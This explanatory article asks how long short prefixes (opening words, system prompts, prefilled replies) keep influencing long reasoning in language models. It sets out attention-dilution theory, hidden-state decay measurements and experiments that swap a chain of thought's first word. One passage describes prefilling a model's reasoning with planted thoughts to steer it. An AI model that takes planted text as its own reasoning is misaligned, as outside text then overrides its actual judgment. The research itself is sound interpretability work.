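# Do short prefixes durably steer long reasoning in language models?

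## What a prefix is and what it would mean for its effect to last

A large language model is a program that continues text. After training on very large collections of writing, it can produce answers, computer code or arguments, one small piece at a time. What it produces depends on the text it starts from, and sometimes on very small parts of that text. For example, changing the first word of a model's reasoning can change how long the reasoning runs. Developers also routinely put one sentence at the top of a conversation, hoping the model will follow it until the end. A prefix is a short piece of text, such as that word or sentence, that comes before the text being studied. Many current models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, so it matters whether a prefix's effect lasts through the reasoning or fades along the way.

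### How a model writes

Text reaches the model as tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, defines these as the basic units of text, such as a word or part of a word. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 100,000 different tokens and sets out the arithmetic of a single step. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

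$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ comes next, and the temperature $\tau$ is a number the user chooses. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the highest-scoring token's probability rises to about 87%. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

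A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and picking one token is a separate step. For this reason, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against describing a model as a predictor of the best next word. A prefix can raise a word's probability from 20% to 30% without changing the word drawn in a particular run, and two runs from the same prompt will usually diverge by chance. Comparing one run with another is therefore weak evidence of a prefix's effect, and researchers need either many runs or the probabilities themselves.

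The scores come from a network of stacked layers, in which each token is represented as a long list of numbers. Each layer connects tokens to one another through attention. At each position, the model weights every token so far by how well its representation matches the one at that position, then adds up the representations in proportion to their weights. Krishnamurthy puts the typical reach of this sum at about 100,000 tokens. Within that reach, the model can use token 1 as directly as token 4,999 when it processes token 5,000, and the user's words enter the sum in the same way as the model's own.

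So the model can still attend to an early prefix. However, the attention weights always add up to one, and a prefix of fixed length has to share that total with more and more later tokens, which is a reason to expect its influence to shrink. A conversation can also exceed the model's context window. When this happens in ChatGPT, OpenAI cuts the history and favours the newest and most relevant parts. A prefix removed this way has no further effect of its own, but it is harder to say what happens to one that remains.

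Reasoning models add a stage before the answer. *Fuel Gauge* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, describes them as models trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. After this training, they reason at length without being asked, writing a chain of thought between two markers and then the conclusion. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes the process as two stages. In the reasoning stage, the model produces each token from the input and the reasoning so far, and in the response stage, from the input, the complete reasoning and the answer so far. By the time the answer begins, a short prefix in the prompt has therefore been followed by a great deal of the model's own text.

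That text can be very long. The documentation for DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, which lets programs use the company's models, gives a default limit of 64,000 output tokens when reasoning is on and a maximum of 384,000. Developers can no longer switch reasoning off in the newest models covered by Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, although most of these models still skip it on easy questions.

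### Where a prefix can stand and what it can contain

A chat model receives its input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. The system prompt comes first and usually holds standing instructions from whoever runs the application. The user's message follows, and both come from outside the model.

A prefix can also be placed in the model's own output. Prefilling means writing the first tokens of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explained the technique to developers who wanted to skip preambles or force a format. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used three versions: reasoning that broke off in mid-sentence, roughly the first 25 words of the visible answer, and an invented complete earlier reply followed by a request for a final decision. Most experiments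 on long reasoning plant the opening of the chain of thought.

The same words have different effects depending on where they are placed. OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and it gives no authority to text in the model's own messages. Under that scheme, the model is not required to obey a prefilled sentence. If the sentence works, it is because the model continues text that reads as its own. *Thinking Intervention* illustrates the difference with a request for a travel itinerary without commas. A reminder in the user's message reads "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." In the model's reasoning, the researchers put the same reminder in the first person: "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas."

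Providers differ in which of these places they let developers write to, and this affects the evidence. From Claude 4.6 onward, Anthropic's interface rejects requests that prefill the latest reply, though developers may still insert earlier replies. DeepSeek still lets developers supply the start of both the answer and the reasoning, as a test feature. OpenAI lets developers send "assistant" messages that its models never wrote, but it hides the raw chain of thought, so outsiders cannot check how the later reasoning changes. For closed models that do not allow prefilled reasoning, Wang and colleagues opened a thinking block inside the visible reply, which only approximates prefilling the actual reasoning. Work on the reasoning itself relies heavily on models that researchers can download and run, and many of those are small.

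The prefix with the least content is an opening word such as "Okay" or "First". It contains no instruction, so any lasting effect is a side effect. If the prefix is instead a wrong or irrelevant thought, the model may notice it and abandon it. Wang and colleagues give a harmless example. When asked to choose between independent and blockbuster games, Claude Opus 4.5 normally chose independent ones. The researchers started its reasoning with praise for the scale and polish of blockbusters. The model continued in that vein for a while, then wrote that some of its most memorable gaming moments came from smaller titles, and chose independent games after all.

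Instructions and hints directly concern the task. If a prompt asks for an itinerary without commas, the ban applies to the whole itinerary, so it is a failure if the effect fades, whereas we want the effect of a planted error to fade. A hint points to a particular answer or method and may be right or wrong. A persona tells the model who to be. Anthropic's example is a single line in the system prompt, "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python". Anthropic tells developers in its guide that even one such sentence makes a difference, but this doesn't establish how long the difference lasts.

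### Three meanings of "durable"

Researchers who call an effect lasting may have any of three results in mind, and each needs its own test.

- **The prefix still shifts the next token.** The experimenter puts the same text after two different prefixes and checks whether the model's probabilities for the next token still differ.
- **Late parts of the reasoning still differ.** The model writes freely after each prefix, and the experimenter compares what it writes hundreds or thousands of tokens later: its length, its method, its tone. The difference has to exceed the difference between repeated runs with the same prefix.
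- **The final answer or behaviour differs.** Only the end counts: whether the sum is right, which option the model picks, whether it keeps to the instruction.

An opening remark can affect the rest of a conversation without affecting its outcome, and the reverse is also possible. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, imagines a long conversation among friends that opens with a remark that the weather looks nice on Wednesday, or on Thursday. The talk moves on to work, a film and somebody's illness. Nobody could tell from the last ten minutes which day the speaker named, so the remark has stopped affecting what anyone says next. Now suppose that early on someone answered "picnic, then" and wrote the day in a calendar. The remark still has no effect on what anyone says next, but it has led the friends to turn up on Wednesday rather than Thursday. Or suppose they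 had already fixed the picnic for Saturday. The mention of Wednesday might still lead them to discuss Wednesday's work and change the rest of the conversation, but the picnic would remain on Saturday.

### Two routes of influence

In the version with the calendar, the remark worked through what people said and wrote because of it. A prefix can do the same. Influence through the text is the effect it has because it changed earlier tokens, which the model then reads. Direct influence is the effect it still has on the next token when all the text in between is held the same. Two prefixes that lead to two different chains of thought cannot reveal which route was at work, since the later tokens may simply respond to different text. Xiang avoids the problem by putting one human-written passage after both prompts and comparing the model's internal states along it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context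 Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) fixes the text in the same way and measures the effect on each token as a difference of logarithms. For two prefixes $A$ and $B$ and a fixed text $y$, it amounts to

$$\delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid A, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid B, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all tokens of the text before token $t$. If $\delta_t$ is zero, the choice of prefix no longer matters to that token.

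The sum of the $\delta_t$ is the change in the log probability of the whole text, so small values can add up to a large effect. A shift of 0.01 changes a token's probability by about one percent, which is far too little to notice. But if 1,000 tokens each shift by that amount with the same sign, the sum is 10, and the whole text is about 22,000 times more probable under one prefix than under the other. Real shifts may well cancel out, but a weak direct influence on each token does not by itself prove that the prefix has no effect on a long text.

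Even when the words are held fixed, the model's internal representations of them can still carry traces of the prefix, because the model computed them with the prefix in context. Later tokens draw on these representations, which Xiang calls relay. Relay looks indirect, but it counts as direct influence here because the visible words are the same with or without the prefix.

A drawback of this method is that the model might never have written the fixed text after that prefix, a situation ordinary users never meet. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) came closer to normal use by fixing only part of the reasoning. They took chains of thought that began with "Okay" or "Alright" on problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. They replaced that word with "To", kept the next 199 tokens unchanged and let the model continue freely. In their smallest model,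 the average length of the remaining reasoning fell from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%.

The changed opening word still had a direct effect after 199 unchanged tokens. The later reasoning was less than a third of its former length, which is a large and durable effect for anyone paying by the token, but the answers were nearly as good as before. These figures also include an indirect effect, because from token 201 onward the model reads new text that the changed word helped to produce.

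A prefix can also change the late text without changing the final answer because late steps may contribute little to that answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each step of a chain of thought contributed to the final prediction. On GSM8K, steps after about step 5 of 6 had almost no influence, or a harmful one. If a prefix changes only the last steps of such a chain, the answer stays the same.

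A claim that an effect is durable should also say how many tokens it lasts for. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) measured the effect of a prompt's framing over the first 100 tokens of poems and fitted the curve $y = ae^{-bx} + c$, in which the effect falls with position $x$ towards a floor $c$. A floor above zero would mean that some of the effect never goes away, but using a floor estimated from 100 tokens to predict the effect at token 5,000 is a guess. Liu and colleagues followed reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens, which is still far short of the 64,000 that DeepSeek allows by default.

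Psychologists have long asked a similar question about people. In priming, an earlier stimulus changes a person's response to a later one without the person intending it. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread". Priming is the natural comparison for prefixes because both involve a small cue, a later response and doubt about how long the effect lasts. It also gives reason for caution, because priming effects on word recognition are well established, but several famous claims that brief cues change what people go on to do failed when other researchers repeated the experiments.

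## How much a prompt still affects each next token: theory and measurement

Two studies from 2026 measured a prompt's direct influence by holding the later text fixed. Xiang compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model's layers. *Production and Perception in LLMs* compared the probabilities that models gave to the words of a poem. Both found that the prompt's effect shrinks as more text follows it, but they fitted different curves to the decline. The two curves give very different predictions at the lengths reasoning models write.

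### Two prompts, one continuation

Xiang collected 400 pairs of prompts, 100 of each of four kinds. Some pairs were a sentence from Wikipedia and the same sentence with one word replaced. Others were two paraphrases, an English sentence and its French translation, or two unrelated sentences. Xiang followed both prompts of each pair with the same passage of Wikipedia text, using eight passages in turn. The prompt offset is the size of the difference between the two hidden states at a given token:

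$$\delta_l(t) = \lVert h_l(x', t) - h_l(x, t) \rVert$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $t$ counts the tokens since the end of the prompt, and $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two hidden states. Below, "trace" means this offset.

A prompt can leave a trace in the hidden state that is too small to matter, so Xiang compared the trace's size with how much hidden states vary between passages. In trained models, this variation stays roughly constant along the text. The prompt therefore becomes harder to identify from the hidden state as the trace shrinks.

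### Dilution and relay

The simplest case is a single layer with uniform attention, in which every token gives equal weight to all the tokens it can attend to. A prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ others receives $P/(P+t)$ of the attention. For a 30-token prompt, that share is half after 30 more tokens, 9% after 300 and 1% after 3,000. Once the text is much longer than the prompt, the share shrinks as $1/t$.

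A real model spreads its attention unevenly. It gives each earlier token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into weights with the same formula it uses for next-token probabilities. The scores are bounded because the model's parameters are fixed and it rescales its hidden states before computing the scores. If the highest and lowest scores at some position differ by $\Delta$, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ generated tokens gets at most $Pe^{\Delta}/(P+t)$ of the attention. Because $\Delta$ is bounded, the prompt's share falls towards zero as the text grows, even if the model favours prompt tokens by a constant factor.

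Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) had already proved this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, while studying whether attention can reliably pick out one item, such as the largest in a list. They showed that with $n$ tokens in view, each token's weight lies between $e^{-\Delta}/n$ and $e^{\Delta}/n$. They also trained an attention layer on lists of up to 16 items. It focused sharply on the largest item in lists of 16, but less sharply as they lengthened the list.

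Dilution is not the whole story, because relay through later tokens adds to the trace from the second layer on. By then, the token at distance $j$ from the prompt has picked up a trace of roughly $P/j$. A token at distance $t$ that averages over all of these collects

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\frac{P}{j} \approx \frac{P \ln t}{t}$$

which is larger than the direct share by a factor of $\ln t$. Each further layer averages again and can add one more such factor. Xiang's theorem puts the steps together:

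$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\delta_L(t)$ is the trace in the last layer, and $P$ is the length of the longer prompt. $C_L$ is a constant that depends on the model but not on $t$ or $P$. The exponent is $L-1$ because the passage's tokens are identical in both runs when they enter the first layer, so that layer has no difference to relay through them. For long texts, the bound scales as $P(\log t)^{L-1}/t$.

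The proof assumes that hidden states stay away from zero at the points where the model rescales them. Xiang checked this on passages of up to 1,024 tokens but did not prove it. The theorem doesn't cover models whose tokens attend only to a recent window of text. The trace falls in the same way in a simplified network with uniform attention, which Xiang solved exactly, so the logarithms are not an artefact of the proof.

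Other theoretical work finds that relay favours early text. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that stacking many layers amplifies the earliest positions, because tokens in deep layers attend to representations that already contain information from the beginning of the text. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) calculated how influence spreads over positions at a finite number of layers. The calculated influence was often U-shaped, with more weight at the start and end of the text than in the middle, and it closely matched measured influence across 30 combinations of model and dataset. A prompt at the start may therefore have more influence than an equally long sentence in the middle, even as its share of the total influence shrinks.

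### Why the theorem leaves the practical question open

The bound falls slowly at first. In a 12-layer model, $(L+\ln t)^{L-1}/t$ shrinks only about sevenfold between token 1 and token 1,000, while $1/t$ shrinks a thousandfold.

The constant is a bigger problem because it grows with $e^{\Delta}$, and trained models have widely spread scores. In the first three layers of a trained model with 160 million parameters, Xiang found a median spread of 17 to 18, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ at least 24 million. The bound begins to restrict the trace only when $t$ is far larger than $Pe^{\Delta}$, which for a 30-token prompt is more than 700 million tokens, well over a thousand times DeepSeek's maximum output. In Google's Gemma models, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of under 6 on about 4,000 tokens of code, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ only about 300. But the bound has to allow for the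 worst case, and the widest spread they saw was 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger one.

Even a bound that did apply would allow a cumulative effect. Xiang derives from the theorem that the two prompts' probabilities for the next token, given the same preceding text, differ by an amount that shrinks at the same rate as the trace. But these differences can add up over a long text. Ignoring the logarithms, suppose the limit on the difference at token $t$ is $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. The limits for tokens 100 to 1,000 add up to about $2.3c$, and so do those for tokens 1,000 to 10,000, so the total grows without bound as the text gets longer. Xiang points out that this doesn't show that a cumulative effect exists, only that the theorem can't rule one out.

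Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, found a similar pattern in ordinary text. Barenholtz used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to measure how much earlier text helps predict later words, then subtracted the help that the same earlier words give in scrambled order. The difference is the benefit of word order alone. Across ten collections of text, this benefit per token was roughly inversely proportional to distance, up to about 1,000 tokens. The text 100 to 1,000 tokens back therefore contributed about as much in total as the text 10 to 100 tokens back, because it contains ten times as many tokens.

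### How fast the trace fades in trained models

The theorem gives no usable number for the rate, so it has to be measured. Xiang fitted a power law, $\delta \propto t^{-\alpha}$, to the trace in two families of open models, Pythia (160 million to 1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion). Beyond the first few layers of the trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7. At 0.6, each tenfold increase in length leaves $10^{-0.6}$, or about a quarter, of the trace, compared with a tenth under pure dilution. A trace of size 1 at token 100 falls to about 0.25 at token 1,000, and would fall to about 0.06 at token 10,000 if the law still held there.

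The size of the change to the prompt made little difference to how fast its trace faded. In the last measured layer of the smallest Pythia model, the decay exponent was 0.69 for pairs that differed in one word and 0.70 for unrelated sentences, although the unrelated sentences left a larger trace. The trace of a paraphrase faded somewhat more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59.

Untrained networks with random parameters keep the trace for longer than trained ones, with exponents of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 beyond the first layers. Relay accounts for most of their late trace. In Pythia-160m, the faster fading appeared between training steps 128 and 512 of 143,000, when relay began to weaken. The power law is present before the model has learned anything about language, so it can't simply be copied from the statistics of text.

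The content of the passage does matter once a model is trained. When Xiang shuffled the sentences, the exponent in the last measured layer of Pythia-1b dropped from 0.60 to 0.48 for one-word changes. Coherent text may give the deeper layers more relevant recent material to attend to, displacing the prompt, but Xiang did not test this explanation. Xiang's passages were unrelated to the prompts, whereas a chain of thought keeps returning to the question in its prompt, so the prompt's trace may well fade at a different rate.

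The rate also appears to change at longer distances. In the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the exponent fell to between 0.23 and 0.57 over the last doubling of length, from about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Xiang traced this slowdown in the first layer to attention that swings about 30% above and below the $1/t$ line. No measurement went past 2,048 tokens, so applying the exponent to a 20,000-token chain of thought is extrapolation.

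The models in these measurements are tiny by current standards, and none had undergone instruction training or the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. They also processed text they had not written. This last limitation may not matter much, since Xiang found in a preliminary run that text generated by the model itself gave exponents within 0.1 of those for human-written text.

The prompt's trace can become very small, but it almost certainly never reaches zero. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. The researchers ran billions of comparisons on six models, found no matches, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input from the hidden states. This is compatible with Xiang's results, because a difference can be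 large enough for an algorithm to find and still have no noticeable effect on the next token.

### Why attention weights are a poor measure of influence

It would be much simpler to look up how much attention the model pays to the prompt. But the weight on a token is only part of what determines its effect. The rest depends on its value vector, the list of numbers that the weight multiplies. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the contribution of token $j$ to the output at position $i$ as

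$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight (not the decay exponent), $v_j$ is the value vector and $o_i$ is the output. A token with a large weight contributes little if its vector is short or at right angles to the output, and it works against the output if its vector points the other way.

This matters most at the start of the text, where a prefix usually appears. Trained models often put a lot of attention on the first token, whatever it is. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of this behaviour, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention within each layer. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it usually carries little information. Heavy attention to an opening "Okay" is therefore not evidence that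 the word steers what follows.

A better test is to remove tokens and see what changes. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the tokens that each of four measures ranked highest and recorded how much the model's predictions worsened. Raw attention weights were the worst of the four at identifying which tokens mattered. They did not remove the sinks, because deleting them does disproportionate damage. The model may need a sink to work properly even if the sink carries little content.

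In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define a token as influential if removing it substantially changes what the model generates. They report that averaging attention weights over all heads does not reliably estimate this influence. Attention became a good guide only after they used removal experiments to learn how much each head should count. Xiang found the same problem. Pythia-160m's attention to the prompt matched the fading of the trace only during a brief phase early in training. Before that phase, the attention weights did not capture the relay, and afterwards the sinks dominated them.

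### Boosting attention to the prompt

If the trace fades because the prompt's share of attention shrinks, restoring that share should stop the fading. Xiang tested this by adding $s \ln\frac{n}{P}$ to the scores of the prompt's tokens, where $n$ is the number of tokens so far, $P$ is the number in the prompt, and $s$ sets the strength. At $s=1$, this exactly cancels dilution under uniform attention. For a 30-token prompt at token 3,000, it multiplies each prompt token's weight relative to other tokens by 100, compared with 10 at $s=0.5$.

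A boost this large might slow the fading just by disrupting the model. To check this, Xiang gave the same boost, as a placebo, to an equally long stretch at the beginning of the passage. The table shows the results for the last measured layer of Pythia-160m. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less accurately.

| Strength $s$ | Exponent, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Rise in perplexity |
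|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the fading far more than the placebo did. The placebo also had some effect, probably because the first words of the passage come right after the prompt and have already absorbed part of it. Xiang also fitted a separate boost for each attention head, which stopped the fading altogether but raised perplexity by at least 140%. Xiang concludes from these results that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks. The half-strength boost, which barely harmed the model, seems to support this. The per-head boost is weaker evidence, because a model whose perplexity has more than doubled is no longer working normally.

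The boost also changed behaviour when Xiang told instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens. The 0.5-billion-parameter model stayed in French to the end in 31% of its outputs without a boost and in 94% with a half-strength boost. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 84% without a boost to between 94% and 100%, depending on the boost.

For the larger model, a constant boost worked as well as a correction that grew with length but had the same average size. As a side effect, the share of the larger model's outputs with text about the instruction in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of that text was filler, since Xiang forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended.

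The 84% figure means that the larger model usually kept to a one-line instruction for 2,000 tokens without help, even though the direct influence of its prompt was presumably fading as in the other models. Something else must help to keep the text in French, and the obvious candidate is the French already generated.

### Probabilities under different prompts

*Production and Perception in LLMs* measured token probabilities, which are more directly tied to what a model writes than hidden states are. Llama-3.1-8B, without instruction training, wrote 100-token poems on 1,089 topics, all animals or pairs of animals, in response to prompts such as "Please write a poem about a rabbit". The researchers then fed each poem back to the model after a different prompt and recorded the new probability of every token. One prompt was a reworded request for a poem, and another presented the poem and asked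 for a rating.

The probability of a token changed by 0.010 on average under the reworded request and by 0.034 under the request for a rating. The effect of the rating request weakened as the poem went on. An exponential curve fitted to tokens 10 to 100 has a decay rate of 0.0083 per token (a half-life of about 84 tokens) and a floor close to zero.

This curve and Xiang's power law would diverge quickly if both continued past the range of the data. Between tokens 100 and 1,000, an effect with a half-life of 84 tokens shrinks by a factor of about 1,700, while one that follows a power law with an exponent of 0.6 shrinks by a factor of about four. A prompt would therefore have almost no direct influence on most of a long chain of thought if the first curve held, but would still have some if the power law did.

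The poem data can't distinguish a slow decline to zero from a fast decline to a permanent floor, because the fitted window covers little more than one half-life. The 95% interval for the decay rate allows half-lives from 38 to 98 tokens. A repeat of the experiment with more prompts gave a half-life of about 33 tokens for the same pair of prompts, with a floor of 0.018, which is more than half of the average effect. The interval for the floor excluded zero in seven of the twelve pairings of a writing prompt with a rating prompt.

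The researchers also ran the test on four other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In two of them, gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect of the rating prompt did not converge on that of a reworded request within the 100 tokens. Both are instruction-trained, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because the effects did converge in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is also instruction-trained.

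Barenholtz's measurements reach ten times as far, and a power law fitted them better than a pure exponential in all ten collections of text. However, they measure how useful word order is in natural writing, not the effect of swapping one prompt for another.

All these curves are averages, which can hide a few positions where the prompt matters a lot. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much preceding text models of 7 to 8 billion parameters need to predict the words they get right with confidence. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough for 75% to 80% of these words. The rest needed more, and some depended on text very far back. A prompt could therefore lose its influence on most words and still determine some of the others. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in reasoning, where attention to the first token at a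 few sensitive positions helps sustain that token's effect on length.

### What survives in text the model writes itself

Holding the later text fixed leaves out the influence a prompt has by changing that text. Xiang examined this influence with three short scenes, generating 32 texts from each prompt. Xiang then used a simple classifier to predict which of two prompts had preceded a short stretch of text, based on its words. Guessing would be right half the time.

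After 512 tokens, the classifier could still identify the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a different genre. The classifier only counted words in windows of 8 or 32 tokens, so it could have missed subtler differences.

The direct effect of the prompt's language fades about as fast as that of a single changed word. The text usually stays in that language anyway, because the prompt sets the language of the first few words and each later word follows text already in that language. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, though, between 4 and 11 of the 32 texts in each scene switched language at some point, mostly to Chinese, the model's most common language.

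A toy model shows how such an effect can last or disappear. Suppose the text is always in one of two states, say English or French, and switches at each token with probability $\varepsilon$. The prefix sets the first state and has no direct influence afterwards. Let $D_n$ be the probability of French after $n$ tokens if the text began in French, minus the same probability if it began in English. At the start, $D_0 = 1$. At each token a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the French texts turn English and the same fraction of the English texts turn French, so the gap shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$:

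$$D_n = (1-2\varepsilon)^n$$

With a switching probability of 0.001, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about 0.135. With 0.01, it is about two in a billion. With a switching probability of zero, the difference is permanent, even though the prefix directly influences only the first token.

Xiang's counts of language switches allow a rough calibration. If switches go only towards Chinese, with probability $a$ per token, the difference after $n$ tokens is $(1-a)^n$. If 4 to 11 of 32 texts switch within 512 tokens, at a steady rate, then $a$ is between about 0.0003 and 0.0008. After 5,000 tokens, between 27% and 2% of the original difference would remain, so a modest uncertainty about the switching rate makes the effect on long texts very uncertain.

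The assumption of a steady rate may also be wrong. A text that has been in French for 3,000 tokens is probably less likely to switch than one that has been in French for 30. If the chance of switching after $n$ tokens is proportional to $1/n$, the difference shrinks as a power of $n$ instead of exponentially, so it lasts much longer.

In a chain of thought, the state might be the method the model is using or a number it has written down. A wrong number that nothing later contradicts behaves like a state with a switching probability near zero, and everything calculated from it will be wrong. If the model often checks its work, the switching probability is higher, and a bad start may not affect the answer.

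## Experiments that change only the opening words

In the three small reasoning models that Liu and colleagues studied, at least 92% of the chains of thought on GSM8K began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", as did almost all of those on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder competition problems. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) had already noted that the longest responses began with "Okay" or "Alright" and the shortest with "To" or "First".

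That pattern alone doesn't show that the opening word affects length, because a model might open with "Okay" on hard problems, which take longer anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore made the models begin with each of the four words on every question, and the difference in length remained.

### Swapping one word and keeping the text after it

Liu and colleagues swapped the first word in starts of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens and let the model continue three times from each. Their baseline was the average of the chain's original ending and two new continuations of the unedited start. The table shows the results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, when "To" replaced "Okay" or "Alright" on GSM8K.

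| Length of the start (tokens) | Remaining length, unedited | Remaining length after "To" | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,608.6 | 274.5 | 17% |
| 100 | 1,565.4 | 358.5 | 23% |
| 150 | 1,472.6 | 404.5 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,461.2 | 419.5 | 29% |

The effect weakens slowly as the unchanged text gets longer. When that text is four times as long, the reduction in length falls from 83% to 71%. Under Xiang's power law, a difference between hidden states would shrink by more than half over the same increase. The two quantities are different in kind, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the word's effect on length lasts longer than its average effect on the model's hidden states.

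On one problem, the model did not recheck its answer when its first word was changed. A shop owner buys goldfish at $0.25, sells them at $0.75, and after a week is 45% short of the price of a $100 tank. How many fish did he sell? The 7-billion-parameter model began with "Okay" and spent its first 200 tokens restating the problem. In the next 659 tokens, it reached the answer of 110 and rechecked it several times, with remarks such as "Wait, let me think again." When "First" replaced "Okay" and the next 199 tokens stayed the same, the model divided $55 by $0.50, got 110 and stopped after 224 tokens.

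Liu and colleagues also made the opposite change, from "To" or "First" to "Okay" or "Alright". Comparing the two changes shows how much the opening word contributes and how much the text after it contributes. In the next table, "long text" is what a model wrote after "Okay" or "Alright", and "short text" is what it wrote after "To" or "First". Every start is 50 tokens long, and the problems come from MATH-500. Each cell gives the average remaining length in tokens and the share of correct answers.

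| Model | Unedited long start | "To" + long text | "Okay" + short text | Unedited short start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3,503 (78.0%) | 1,368 (73.5%) | 2,806 (77.6%) | 354 (66.5%) |
| Qwen-7B | 2,960 (88.3%) | 2,133 (88.4%) | 1,786 (86.4%) | 333 (75.8%) |
| Llama-8B | 3,253 (81.7%) | 2,236 (79.3%) | 2,272 (78.1%) | 337 (58.6%) |

Both the opening word and the other 49 tokens affect the length of the reasoning. Changing only the word changes the length a great deal in every row. With a short opening word, long text leads to four to seven times as much further reasoning as short text does. The word has a larger effect than the text in the smallest model, a somewhat smaller effect in Qwen-7B, and about the same effect in Llama-8B.

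The table also explains why the swap affects accuracy more in one direction than the other. Changing "Okay" to "To" lowers accuracy by at most a few points, whereas changing "To" to "Okay" raises it by 11 to 20. Accuracy is much lower only when the word and the text both belong to the short style. A chain that began in the long style still continues for over a thousand tokens after the swap, which is apparently enough for most of these problems. On the easier GSM8K, changing "To" to "Okay" at token 50 added only 1 to 5 points.

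The size of the effect also depends on the task. After 200 tokens, switching to "To" or "First" left 59–81% of the remaining length on MATH-500, 58–85% on FOLIO (a set of logic problems), and 87–95% on HumanEval (a set of 164 Python programming tasks). The reverse switch lengthened the reasoning about code by 23–59%, a much smaller effect than on arithmetic.

### A few positions carry most of the difference

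To find where the first word acts, Liu and colleagues held a chain of thought fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities at every position under two different opening words. Let $p_t$ be the probabilities at position $t$ when the chain starts with "First", and $q_t$ the probabilities when it starts with "Okay". Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$J_t = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q_t \,\|\, m_t), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + q_t)$$

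Here $D(p\,\|\,m)$ is the average of $\log(p/m)$, weighted by $p$. $J_t$ is zero if the opening word doesn't change the probabilities at that position, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different.

Most positions had values near zero, and the top 10% accounted for 69% to 82% of the total across three models and two sets of problems. These peaks were larger and more frequent early in the chain, but they kept appearing later. Attention to the first word also tended to be higher at the peaks.

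Attention weights are weak evidence of influence, so Liu and colleagues intervened. Wherever $J_t$ exceeded a threshold, they blocked all attention from that position to the first word of the reasoning. On the two sets of mathematics problems, this cut the gap in length between "First" and "Okay" by 51% to 96%. As a control, they blocked attention at every third position regardless of $J_t$, which affected more positions (33%, against 0.6% to 23% for the targeted version) but closed less of the gap. But on HumanEval, the control worked better than the targeted version in two of the three models. The original gap was smaller there, and very few positions exceeded the thresholds.

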